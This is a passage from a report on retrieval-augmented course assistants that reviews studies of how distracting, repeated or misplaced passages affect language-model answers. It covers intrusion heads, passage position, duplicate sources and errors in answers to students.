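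The output of each intrusion head splits into a part that comes from the added sentence and a part that comes from the rest of the prompt. The first part promotes words like "computers" and has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Nearly all of the lost support for "Berlin" is in the second part, which means that the question's own words now contribute less to the answer. This is clearest in GPT-2 XL, where support for the right answer fell by 2.95 in a set of twenty such heads, and the added sentence directly accounted for only 0.04 of that. In Llama-3.1-8B, the whole fall was only 0.06.

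Part of the weakening probably comes from adding text of any kind, whether or not it is about computers. When the team compared the irrelevant sentence with neutral filler of the same length, the difference in support for the right answer shrank considerably, but the irrelevant sentence still promoted its own words.

### Masking ten heads

If a few attention heads cause much of the problem, preventing them from attending to the added text should help. The team did this for about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, but did not block heads that also fetch answers from helpful passages. The attention weights in a blocked head still add up to 1, so the rest of the prompt gets a larger share of that head's attention.

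They tried the mask on two sets of arithmetic problems, on HotpotQA (questions that need two Wikipedia passages) and on PubMedQA (questions about medical abstracts), each with irrelevant material added. They measured success as the share of lost accuracy that came back:

recovery = (E − D) / (C − D)

C is accuracy without the irrelevant material, D is accuracy with it, and E is accuracy with the material and the mask. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68% with the two supporting passages and 18% after the team added eight others. The mask raised accuracy to 47%, so recovery was (47 − 18) / (68 − 18) = 58%.

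The average over the four tasks was 57%. The paper gives two figures for PubMedQA, 63% in the main text and 45% in an appendix, and with the lower one the average would be about 52%. With four added HotpotQA passages instead of eight, the mask did not help Llama and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 4 points.

In a second intervention, which recovered 97.6%, the team ran the model on the prompt without the irrelevant material, saved the last token's vector from a late layer, and swapped it into the run that included the material. They call this an oracle because it requires the clean prompt, and anyone who had that prompt could use it directly. The result shows that the damage reaches the answer through the last token's vector and can be undone there. But in Llama the team made the swap at layer 30 of 32, when little computation remained, so a result close to that of the clean prompt was to be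 expected.

The mask is not yet a practical remedy for schools. The team measured its effect on task accuracy only in four base models of about 7 billion parameters, while course assistants run on models trained to follow instructions. The team also controlled the added material. Using the mask requires access to a model's internals, which hosted commercial services do not normally give. The mask also does not distinguish helpful passages from irrelevant ones. When a prompt held one sentence of each kind, blocking twenty heads from attending to either sentence made the right answer less likely in three of the five models.

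### Words that gain just by being there

*Llama See, Llama Do* had described a simpler effect in 2025, contextual entrainment, in which the model gives a higher logit to any token that appeared in the prompt, even a random word. If "Promotion" comes before a question about the colour of a mango, the model becomes more likely to answer "Promotion". Such words usually start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text can multiply it by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

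The researchers then searched Llama-3.1-8B for the attention heads responsible for entrainment, and found 36 for questions about capital cities. Adding a sentence about another country's capital raised that wrong capital's average rank among possible next tokens from 1,757 to 38. With the 36 heads switched off, it ranked 1,290. The right capital stayed in first place throughout, so entrainment can be strong without changing the answer. Entrainment matters more when the right word has only a narrow lead.

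Entrainment makes the wrong word more likely, whereas the intrusion study is mainly about why the right word loses support. The two effects also seem to involve different attention heads. None of the 36 entrainment heads is among the top 20 intrusion heads in the same model, but this is weak evidence because chance would produce an overlap of only 0.7 heads. Their positions are stronger evidence, since only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads are in the last third of the layers. Entrainment heads also vary with the type of fact, while the intrusion study found nearly the same ten heads across six tasks within each model.

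Both effects could change the osmosis question. Passage C, on diffusion, would make the word "particles" slightly more likely in any sentence the generator writes, and its presence alone could weaken the influence of the teacher's request. No one has measured either effect on this kind of prompt.

### Small models that lose answers they knew

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured the cost in wrong answers. The study first put questions to models without any passages and labelled each question "known" or "unknown" for each model, depending on whether it answered correctly. Then it asked again with passages. In one condition the passages came from an ordinary search of 500,000 Wikipedia extracts. In the other, a passage containing the accepted answer always came first. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

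| Questions | Share of all questions | No passages | Searched passages | Answer passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 81.5% | 0% | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| Known | 18.5% | 100% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

With searched passages, the model gained 8.0 points on the unknown questions and lost 51.2 on the known ones. Weighting each change by its share gives the net effect:

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3.0 points

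The model would have done better without search. If the answer passage always came first, the same calculation would give 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 ≈ +4.2 points. The three smaller models, with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, also scored 1.3 to 1.9 points lower with retrieved passages than without them.

At these rates, search lowers the total number of correct answers for any model that can already answer more than 13.5% of the questions correctly, because 8.0 / (8.0 + 51.2) = 0.135. Models can probably answer many questions on standard school topics, since so much has been written about them. If the same rates held for those topics, search would do more harm on questions about osmosis than on questions about a lecturer's own case study.

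The rates are doubtful, however. Pandey counted a reply as correct only if it matched the accepted answer exactly, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra", followed by a remark about its history, was marked wrong. Adding a passage makes such replies more likely, and accepting them would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Under the more lenient scoring of Amiraz and colleagues, the same model answered 82.4% of questions correctly when given a single passage containing the answer. They did not exclude questions the model already knew, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Pandey's search also returned a passage with the answer in its top five results for only 28% of the questions from one source and 21% from the other. The model's score on the questions it already knew starts at 100% by definition, so any change to the prompt can only lower it.

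Pandey's finding that retrieved passages lowered scores is more believable than the size of the drop. Llama-3.1-8B, which Pandey ran without the compression applied to the other models, also fell, from 24.0% without passages to between 16.5% and 17.5% with three search methods. The wording of the instruction made little difference. On 200 questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.5% with no passages, 12.0% when told to answer from the passages, and 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped.

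This matters most for schools that have tight budgets or rules against sending students' data to outside companies, because they are the most likely to run a small model on their own computers. A small model benefits less from a good passage. Its answers from memory also probably have a narrower lead over the alternatives, so a shift in logits that wouldn't change a larger model's output can change what it writes. Compressing a model to fit on a cheap machine may weaken it further, though Pandey did not test that separately.

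### Where the passage stands in the prompt

The order of the passages can also matter. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The model answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the document came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no documents, it scored 56.1%, which was better than when the answer came tenth. Replacing the related documents with random ones raised the scores, but accuracy was still lowest when the answer was near the middle.

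GPT-3.5-Turbo is out of date, and the dip is much shallower in newer models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-document test in October 2026 with eight models and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions and five positions, a gap of 2 points may be little more than chance. The gaps were often larger in other languages, up to 9.8 points for the smallest model in Spanish, and smaller still for models that reason at length before answering. But the other documents were random, which makes the right one easier to spot than it would be among real search results.

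Older and smaller models can still do badly. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) placed evidence inside an unrelated text about llamas and asked five open models whether it supported or refuted a claim. On one set of claims, Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time with the evidence alone and 62% with no evidence. With the evidence halfway through a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, it was right 52% of the time, close to guessing. Accuracy varied much less for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for the 8-billion-parameter one.

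Developers sometimes put the best passages at one end of the prompt, but which end is better depends on the model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the end of the prompt as usually the stronger position in large models. In *LongCrafter* (2026), some models of 7 to 8 billion parameters got steadily worse at finding the right document as it moved later among 20, with one falling to 40%. Training on purpose-built data removed nearly all of the decline.

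Reordering real search results seems to achieve little. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found that position made a difference of up to about 5 points in controlled tests with one relevant passage, and that distracting passages do more harm in the favoured positions. Distracting passages also tend to rank highly, so a rule that moves the top results to the best positions moves them there too. With five passages from a real search, none of the ordering schemes tested did significantly better than random shuffling in any of four models.

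The position of the request can matter far more. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school arithmetic problem either at the end of a long prompt or in the middle, surrounded by other problems with worked solutions, much like a textbook chapter with exercises. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% in the middle. For three of the four newer models, scores differed by at most 6 points between the two positions, but when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. Each condition had only 50 problems, so the figures are rough. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end of the prompt brought all nine models within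 4 points of their normal scores.

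## Repeated passages and independent sources

Repeating the request can help a model find its task, but repeating a passage only gives the generator information it already has. Repeated passages can easily occur because the retriever scores each passage separately. If a definition of osmosis scores well, its copies do too, and the same definition can fill several of the five places.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured how often searches of long documents with text and images return more than one page containing the same fact. For 48 of its questions, the answer appeared on more than one page. With five pages retrieved, the results for about half of these questions included both the page labelled as the source and another page with the same fact. The study chose these questions because their answers were repeated, so the figure does not measure how common repetition is in general.

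### Four kinds of repetition

Course collections probably contain more repetition than most. *BLADE* indexes textbooks, slides, readings and lecture transcripts together, so a search can return the same definition from the book, a slide, and a transcript of the lecturer reading that slide aloud. "Redundancy" can refer to four situations, which affect the output differently.

| Kind | How it gets into a course collection | What it adds to the textbook's definition |
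|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | A lecturer uploads last year's handout again, or two modules share a reading | Nothing |
| Paraphrase of one source | Slides condensed from the textbook, or students' shared notes on those slides | New wording, and perhaps new mistakes |
| Separate source for the same fact | A second textbook by other authors | New wording and a check on the fact |
| Partial overlap | An older edition, or neighbouring passages that share some text | Whatever lies outside the overlap |

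Paraphrases are the hardest repeats to recognise, and software now produces them in bulk. *AI-Generated Slides* (2026) tested tools that turn textbook material into lecture slides for a university web programming course. *Slide2Text* (2025) describes a system that turns slides into textbook chapters. Either way, the collection ends up with two documents that look unrelated but have one origin, and an error in the original will probably be in both. Comparing the wording may not reveal the link. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that a standard duplicate detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints of news articles to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

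Partial overlap often comes from the indexing software. TeachMateGPT indexes text in passages of three sizes, so one sentence can be retrieved three times. Old editions are harder to handle, because a page may differ from its newer version in only one figure.

A separate source is worth more than a copy because it can be right when the textbook is wrong. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a formula for this. If k sources make errors of the same typical size, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, the sources are together worth this many independent ones:

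k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Three copies of a page share every error, so ρ = 1 and they count as 3 / 3 = 1 source. Three books by authors who worked independently have ρ = 0 and count as 3 sources. If the three authors relied partly on the same older book, ρ might be 0.5, and the books would count as 3 / 2 = 1.5 sources. The formula applies to numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, so it is only an analogy for sentences in a textbook, but it shows why the number of passages is a poor guide to how well they support a fact.

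### One undisputed fact

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, August 2026) compared copies, paraphrases and different documents under the same conditions. The study used FictionalQA, a collection of 1,500 documents about 100 invented events, so the models could not know the answers from training. Without documents, the models answered only 2% to 4% of the questions correctly.

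The documents come in five genres: news, blogs, social media, corporate text and encyclopaedia articles. Ross and colleagues kept the 1,900 questions that had a usable document in every genre. A document was usable if GPT-4o could work out the accepted answer from it alone, even if the answer's exact words did not appear there. Each prompt contained one to five documents, which were copies of one document, rewordings of it by another language model, or documents from different genres. A language model judged the answers.

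| Model | One document | Five copies | Five rewordings | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Copies and rewordings changed the scores by less than 4 points in either direction, and most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Documents from other genres raised every model's scores, and each additional one raised them further. With five genres, scores were 11 to 24 points higher than with one document.

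The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 17% to 47%. These are relative gains over the score with the same number of copies, not percentage points. Gemma-3-12B scored 68.2 with five copies and 11.9 points higher with five genres, a relative gain of 17%. Llama-3.2-1B scored 52.5 with five copies and 24.7 points higher with five genres, a relative gain of 47%.

A single reworded document scored 2 to 6 points lower than the original, even though the rewriting model was instructed to keep all the information. Adding more rewordings made up some or all of the loss, perhaps because each one made different details less clear. A slide that reduces a page to three bullet points presumably loses more information than a rewording does.

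The advantage of different genres does not depend on a document stating word for word an answer that the original only implies. Ross and colleagues tested this by removing every document that contained the accepted answer as a phrase, or its main words close together in any order. This left 252 questions, which they tried only on Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 41.7% with one document, 42.9% with five copies, 47.6% with five rewordings and 64.7% with five genres.

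Ross and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from variety of genre and not from better information. The check does not establish this, because two documents can both lack the exact phrase and still differ in how clearly they convey the answer. GPT-4o could infer the answer from every document, but the much smaller models in the test often could not.

The results for single genres also suggest that clarity matters. Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.6% of questions correctly when given one encyclopaedia article, compared with 61.9% when given one social media post. With all five genres together, it answered 87.8% correctly, only about 3 points more than with the encyclopaedia article alone. Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with one encyclopaedia article (82.4%) than with all five genres (80.1%). The comparison is rough because the single-genre figures come from a larger and slightly easier set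 of questions, which also differed between genres. Still, much of the gain from variety may come from a better chance of including a document that the model can read easily. If so, adding a good textbook to a collection of students' notes would help much more than adding the notes to the textbook.

In this experiment, every document in the prompt supported the answer. A retriever that selects for variety cannot guarantee that, because some of the passages it finds will differ by being off topic.

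Jain and Vedam (2026) also found in *CUE-R* that duplicate passages had little effect on correctness, this time with real facts. They gave Qwen-3 8B five passages for each of 200 questions that require information from two Wikipedia articles. They added a second copy of one passage, usually one that the model had reported using. The model answered 58.5% of the questions correctly with or without the copy, whereas removing the passage cut the score to 28.5%. On 100 questions, GPT-5.2's score fell from 69% to 67% with the copy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

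The copy did affect which passages the models reported using. For Qwen-3 8B, the share of reported passages that came from the right articles rose from 82.3% to 84.5%. This need not mean that the model used its sources better. If it names one right passage and one wrong one, the share is 1/2, and also naming a copy of the right passage raises it to 2/3. On one question comparing two musical acts, the model kept its correct answer, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5. In a course assistant that displays its sources, a student could mistake links to a passage and its copy for two independent confirmations.

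### Crowding out

A copy that does no harm to one answer can still take the place of something useful. Suppose the teacher now wants a five-question quiz on diffusion, osmosis, active transport, transpiration and root hairs. The system still retrieves five passages, and each passage covers one topic. If three of them are copies of the osmosis definition, only two places are left, so the prompt covers at most three topics. With k places and c copies of one passage, the limit is:

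k − c + 1 = 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 topics

The generator has to cover the missing topics from its training, leave them out, or write more questions about osmosis instead. Paraphrases and independent sources also take up places among the retrieved passages. A second textbook's definition of osmosis is a useful check on the first, but in this quiz it takes the place of a passage on another topic. Developers can remove duplicates or use maximal marginal relevance, which favours passages unlike those already chosen, but neither technique identifies whether the teacher wants another topic or a second source on the same one.

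Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, measured crowding out on 56 general questions that need long answers, each with a list of facts that a complete answer should contain. When the researchers selected documents using labels that showed which facts each one contained, five documents covered 85.8% of the facts. Ten documents from a strong retriever trained to find documents that complement one another covered only 76.2%.

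Better coverage in the retrieved documents tends to lead to more complete text. In *Beyond Relevance: On the Relationship Between Retrieval and RAG Information Coverage*, Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) combined 15 retrieval set-ups with up to four ways of writing the answer. They used 19 detailed requests for reports based on news articles and 55 shorter questions. For each request, they compared scores for the retrieved documents with the share of necessary facts that appeared in the finished text.

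On the report requests, scores that measured coverage and discounted repeated facts correlated with the completeness of the text at 0.26 to 0.56. Scores based on relevance correlated at −0.02 to 0.14, so they barely helped predict which reports would be complete. The gap was much smaller on the shorter questions, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.44 for coverage and 0.29 to 0.35 for relevance. A single good document often answers a short question, whereas a report needs several that complement each other. Lesson drafts and revision guides are probably more like the reports.

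The study separates the effect of redundancy from the effect of finding the right facts by comparing two of its scores. Both use the same list of facts, but one gives less credit for a fact that a higher-ranked document has already supplied. That score had the higher correlation in all seven combinations of request type and writing method, although the difference was negligible in one of them.

The advantage of coverage is less clear when the aim is to choose a retriever. Samuel and colleagues also averaged the scores over all requests to compare the 15 retrieval set-ups. With the simplest writing method on the report requests, the correlation was 0.81 for coverage that discounted repeated facts and 0.85 for relevance. With a method that searches again when it finds gaps, the correlation for coverage was only 0.29, perhaps because later searches can make up for a poor first one.

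A retrieved fact may also be missing from the generated text. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B ten documents selected with the labels, and then ten selected by their own system without them. The documents selected with the labels covered substantially more facts, but the model's answers did not. The researchers then had the model identify the documents it had underused and rewrite its answer from the same ten. After two such passes, the share of essential facts that the answers fully covered rose by 8.6 points. Some apparent crowding out may therefore be the generator's failure to use the documents it has.

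### When answers compete

Repetition has a much larger effect when the model has to choose between answers. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. In the main test of repetition, each model first answered without documents. Naphade then added up to ten paragraphs arguing for the opposite answer. They were either different paragraphs from the web or rewordings of a single one.

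| Model | Changed its answer: different paragraphs | Changed its answer: rewordings of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Rewordings changed more answers than different paragraphs did in every model, but it took more of them to change an answer. When a model changed its answer, it did so after an average of 1.7 to 2.2 rewordings, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 different paragraphs. With only one or two paragraphs in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer more often for different paragraphs, and rewordings became more effective only as more were added.

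The questions have no agreed answers, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. The rewording may also have made the argument clearer. An automatic rating classed three quarters of the web paragraphs as weak evidence, and one of the published examples is an entry from a bibliography. When Naphade started with one paragraph on each side, the models changed their answers less often. In that test, Llama-3.1-70B gave more weight to different paragraphs than to rewordings, but some smaller models still gave more weight to rewordings.

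Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the number of sources separately from the number of times the information appears. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the models had to choose between them. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media account, the models generally favoured the government's version. The researchers then strengthened the social media version in three ways.

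| Social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| One table, credited to both accounts | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, both from one account | 30.0 points |

Printing the table twice reversed the preference in all 13 models, even when both copies named the same account. Adding a second account without repeating the table had little effect. Instructing the models to consider the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original preference. The models had to pick an option without reasoning first, so the results may differ for models that reason before answering.

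Repetition can also matter when the documents don't conflict. Metales and colleagues showed four models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims in them were true. After one report, Llama-3.2-3B accepted 6% of the false claims. After three identical reports from different outlets, it accepted 71%. For the 14-billion-parameter phi4, the share rose from 21% to 90%. With ten identical reports, the shares fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. The models accepted true claims at nearly the same rates, because nothing in the prompt distinguished them from the false ones.

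Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive to copies but very sensitive to paraphrases. It accepted 64% of the false claims after one report, 76% after three copies and 100% after three paraphrased reports. The increase from one report to three copies could be due to chance, but the difference between copies and paraphrases was too large for that. A stronger model may therefore recognise a handout uploaded twice but still treat a textbook page and the slide based on it as two sources.

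The way software divides a text can change its influence on a model's answer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested four small open models on questions that were open to dispute, with material on both sides. They supplied the same 160 words from one document either as one record or as four. Dividing the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. In a course assistant, a textbook page split into four short passages might therefore outweigh an equally good page left whole.

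These findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because the tasks differ. In the Ross study, the model only had to find the one answer on offer. Extra copies would not change an answer it had already found in the first copy, and they were unlikely to help if it could not work out the answer from that copy. Naphade and Schuster and colleagues gave the models a reason to answer differently, so extra support for one answer could decide the result. In the test by Metales and colleagues, the model had to judge whether a claim was true, so the amount of apparent support mattered again. The size of the effect also depends on the model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models give exact repetitions much less weight than separate messages.

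An extra copy of a passage in a course collection is harmless if the request concerns one undisputed fact and the prompt has room for it. It is wasteful if the request covers several topics and the copy displaces material on one of them, and misleading if the sources disagree and the repeated one is wrong. Suppose a lecturer copies the misprinted sentence about osmosis from the worksheet onto a slide, and students copy it from the slide into their shared notes. A search could then return three passages with the wrong direction and one textbook page with the right one. The three wrong passages should count as one source because they all come from the same misprint, but a small model may well follow the majority. No published experiment has tested this with real course documents.

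Stating where the passages come from helps only some models. When Metales and colleagues added a note that all three copies came from one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims. Llama-3.2-3B still accepted 74% and phi4 82%.

The newest models can do better if they are told exactly how the sources are related. Shao and colleagues gave models six short reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source depended on each other. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. Telling these models to count each source only once made their answers worse, because it made them ignore four of the six reports. The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports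 were independent but better when they were copies. A school would therefore need to know which of its documents derive from which to give the right instruction. The document titles and slide numbers that Beacon stores would not show that a slide came from the textbook.

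## Errors in answers to students

A student who asks a course assistant about osmosis may not know enough to notice a mistake in the answer. Studies of course assistants' answers use real textbooks, course documents and students' questions, so they are closer to the classroom than the experiments with encyclopaedia articles. But most are small, several use models from 2023 or 2024, and few vary the retrieved passages while keeping everything else the same.

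### Correct, faithful, in scope, suitable

There are four things to check in an answer to a student: whether it is true, whether the retrieved passages support it, whether it is within the scope of the course, and whether the student can use it. It helps to check the last two separately because an answer can fit the course and still not help the student.

*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, which describes the business-school tutor CourseChat, reports an answer that looked faithful but was wrong. In one test, the tutor's developers gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model a fixed set of passages for each of twelve cases and required it to support its answers with exact quotations. Software then checked that the quotations and source numbers were genuine. Nine answers passed, but one turned a conditional benefit of holding cash into a guarantee, even though its citation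 would have led a student to a real quotation from the course material.

That answer passed a faithfulness check but was not strictly faithful, because the passage did not support a guarantee. Even a fully faithful answer can be wrong if it repeats a mistake in the course material or applies a true passage to the wrong thing, as an answer based on Passage E would. If an evaluation of a course assistant treats the course material as correct, it is unlikely to catch mistakes repeated from that material.

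An answer can be correct but outside the course. *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning Computer Science Principles* (Frazier, Damevski and Pollock, 2026) gives an example from a US high-school course. The study compared chatbots and web search among 45 students aged 14 to 17. One chatbot, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 without any course documents, produced material that included implementations of binary search, a method of finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Such code may work, but the syllabus excludes it. A passage retrieved from a more advanced course could easily cause the same mismatch, although retrieval noise did not cause this one.

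An answer's scope matters most when students will be examined on a set book. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), an interview study, describes a vice-principal who limited staff use of ChatGPT because an answer produced with AI had disagreed with the set book. Another teacher warned that ChatGPT is "not an O-level teacher" and could explain a topic in far more depth than the syllabus required.

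An answer can also be true and on the syllabus but of little use to the learner. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, analysed 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up and shared. One chatbot, a physics tutor with an OpenStax textbook as its reference, was meant to guide students through problems step by step. In about 54% of its 113 conversations, it revealed a full solution before the student had attempted the problem, which defeats the purpose of the exercise even if the solution is perfect. This chatbot accounted for roughly four fifths of all such cases in the study, so the fault probably lay more in its set-up than in chatbots in general.

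*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), a study of a tutoring system used in several courses, reports the opposite mismatch, in which an answer is good but not faithful. The researchers generated test questions from each course's learning objectives, whether or not the course documents covered them. When the documents lacked the material, the tutor could still answer correctly from its training, but the answer scored low on faithfulness because no passage supported it. A low score can therefore result from missing course material rather than an error in the answer.

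### A mathematics textbook

Similarity search is difficult in mathematics textbooks because the same terms recur in chapter after chapter. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering on Math Textbook*, tested several ways of searching a 628-page undergraduate book, and extended the work in a 2026 conference paper with nearly the same title. They had gpt-4o-mini write a question and an answer from each page. Two of the researchers, who had studied from the book, then removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 477. The researchers measured how often each search method found the page a question came from, and how closely the generated answer matched gpt-4o-mini's original answer.

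Chen and colleagues compared plain similarity search with GraphRAG, a method from Microsoft Research. GraphRAG uses a language model to extract the concepts in a text and the links between them, then retrieves clusters of linked concepts. It suits questions that connect several parts of a book, but for a question about one theorem it also retrieves a great deal of neighbouring material.

| Method | Average text retrieved | Right page found | Answer score (0 to 1) |
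|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | None | – | 0.475 |
| Plain search, 1 page | 899 tokens | 68.6% | 0.523 |
| Plain search, 3 pages | 2,339 tokens | 91.0% | 0.543 |
| Plain search, 5 pages | 3,743 tokens | 95.8% | 0.544 |
| GraphRAG | 46,949 tokens | 84.5% or 91.4% | 0.525 or 0.524 |

(The plain searches use voyage-3-large, the best of the five embedding models. The two GraphRAG figures come from gpt-4o-mini and o3-mini, respectively.)

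GraphRAG supplied over twelve times as much text as a five-page search, found the right page less often and led to slightly worse answers. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that so much context overwhelms the generator seems too strong, because answers with GraphRAG still scored about 0.05 higher than answers without retrieval, and about the same as answers from a single page. Extra pages also did little harm in the plain searches, where going from five pages to ten changed the score from 0.544 to 0.547 with voyage-3-large and from 0.541 to 0.539 with another leading model.

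The answer score is also a rough one. It is an F1 score, which counts shared words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the generated answer's words that appear in the stored answer, and recall is the share of the stored answer's words that appear in the generated one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the stored answer is "0 is a natural number" and the generated answer is "natural number include 0". Three words match, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.67. But the false answer "0 is not a natural number" would have an F1 of 0.91, because it contains all five stored words and adds only one. A difference of 0.02 is therefore weak evidence of whether the answers were true.

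With voyage-3-large, the first page retrieved was wrong for 150 questions. In 63.3% of these cases it came from the right chapter, and the median miss was three pages away. Chen and colleagues point out that a student who asks about a proof and lands on the neighbouring page with the theorem has still found something worth reading. That is fair when the assistant suggests where to look. But when the generator writes an answer from the page, a theorem without its proof is a distracting passage, because it is close in topic but lacks what the student asked for.

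Another 35.3% of the misses, or about 11% of all questions, led to a different chapter. Chen and colleagues attribute these to terms that several chapters share. Real students would probably see more misses of both kinds. The questions shared 72% of their words with the book's pages because gpt-4o-mini wrote each one from a page. A confused student is unlikely to use as much of the book's vocabulary.

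The 2026 version added a model that a university could run on its own machines, a compressed Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters. Retrieval raised its score from 0.276 to 0.384, a relative gain of 39%, compared with 16% for gpt-4o-mini (0.475 to 0.552). Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that weaker models benefit more from retrieval. Pandey, by contrast, found that small models lost accuracy when given retrieved passages, but the Qwen model is larger than those, and retrieval can add more when the questions are about one particular textbook.

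The scoring may also explain part of the difference. Because gpt-4o-mini wrote the stored answers, its own replies were more likely to match their wording. Qwen3.5 may have known the mathematics but phrased it differently, in which case some of its gain from retrieval came from using the textbook's wording. Even with retrieval, Qwen3.5 scored lower than gpt-4o-mini did without it.

Chen and colleagues also had gpt-4o-mini rerank the retrieved pages, with mixed results. The figures below show how often the right page came first.

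| Embedding model | Before reranking | After reranking 5 pages | After reranking 10 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 68.6% | 59.3% | 50.5% |
| nv-embed-v2 | 58.5% | 58.9% | 51.6% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 54.9% | 58.5% | 49.1% |

With five pages, reranking helped the weakest of these retrievers and harmed the strongest. With ten, it harmed all three, and gpt-4o-mini sometimes listed page numbers that were not among the results. These findings may not apply to newer models or to programs built specifically for reranking, but they suggest that developers should measure the effect of reranking on the textbook they are using before adding it.

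### Questions that the course does not cover

Every question in the textbook study had an answer in the book, but students also ask about things their course documents leave out. *Design and Evaluation of a RAG-Based Educational Assistant Grounded in Course Materials* (Borrás-Gené, 2026) describes an assistant for a Spanish vocational programme in network and systems administration. Nineteen students and an instructor used it in a practical session, and their questionnaire responses were largely positive. Borrás-Gené then tested the system with 30 prepared questions and rated its answers to the 16 fully answerable ones as completely correct in 13 cases and partly correct in three. Eight other questions deliberately asked about material outside the course documents, and the assistant refused to answer seven of them.

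The eighth was about Routes in OpenShift, a commercial platform built on Kubernetes, which is a system for running applications across many computers. A Route gives an application a web address that people outside the system can reach. The course documents covered Kubernetes but did not support an answer about Routes. The search returned the Kubernetes text, and the assistant answered from it.

This is a clear example of a distracting passage. The Kubernetes material may have been accurate, but it shared much of its vocabulary with the question and described closely related technology, so it made an answer seem possible without containing one. An unrelated passage, such as one about printers, would have given the model much less material for an answer. Amiraz and colleagues measure distraction by how likely a model is to answer from a passage when it should decline, as the assistant did here.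 The course text did not support what the assistant told the student about Routes, even if that answer happened to be correct.

The assistant relied entirely on the generator to decide when to refuse a question. According to a June 2026 preprint of the same paper, it always passed the five highest-scoring passages to gpt-4o-mini, with an instruction to give a set refusal message if they were insufficient. It had no minimum similarity score for passages. A minimum might not have helped, because the Kubernetes passages probably scored well.

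One failure in eight questions is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 50%. The rate would also depend on how close the missing topics were to those in the documents. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026) gives further evidence from a system that searches university syllabuses. On 25 questions that the syllabuses could not answer, the decline in refusals differed between search methods. The researchers infer that the type of noise matters as well as the amount of text, and they single out the risk from related passages that do not support an answer.

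### The right topic but the wrong kind of passage

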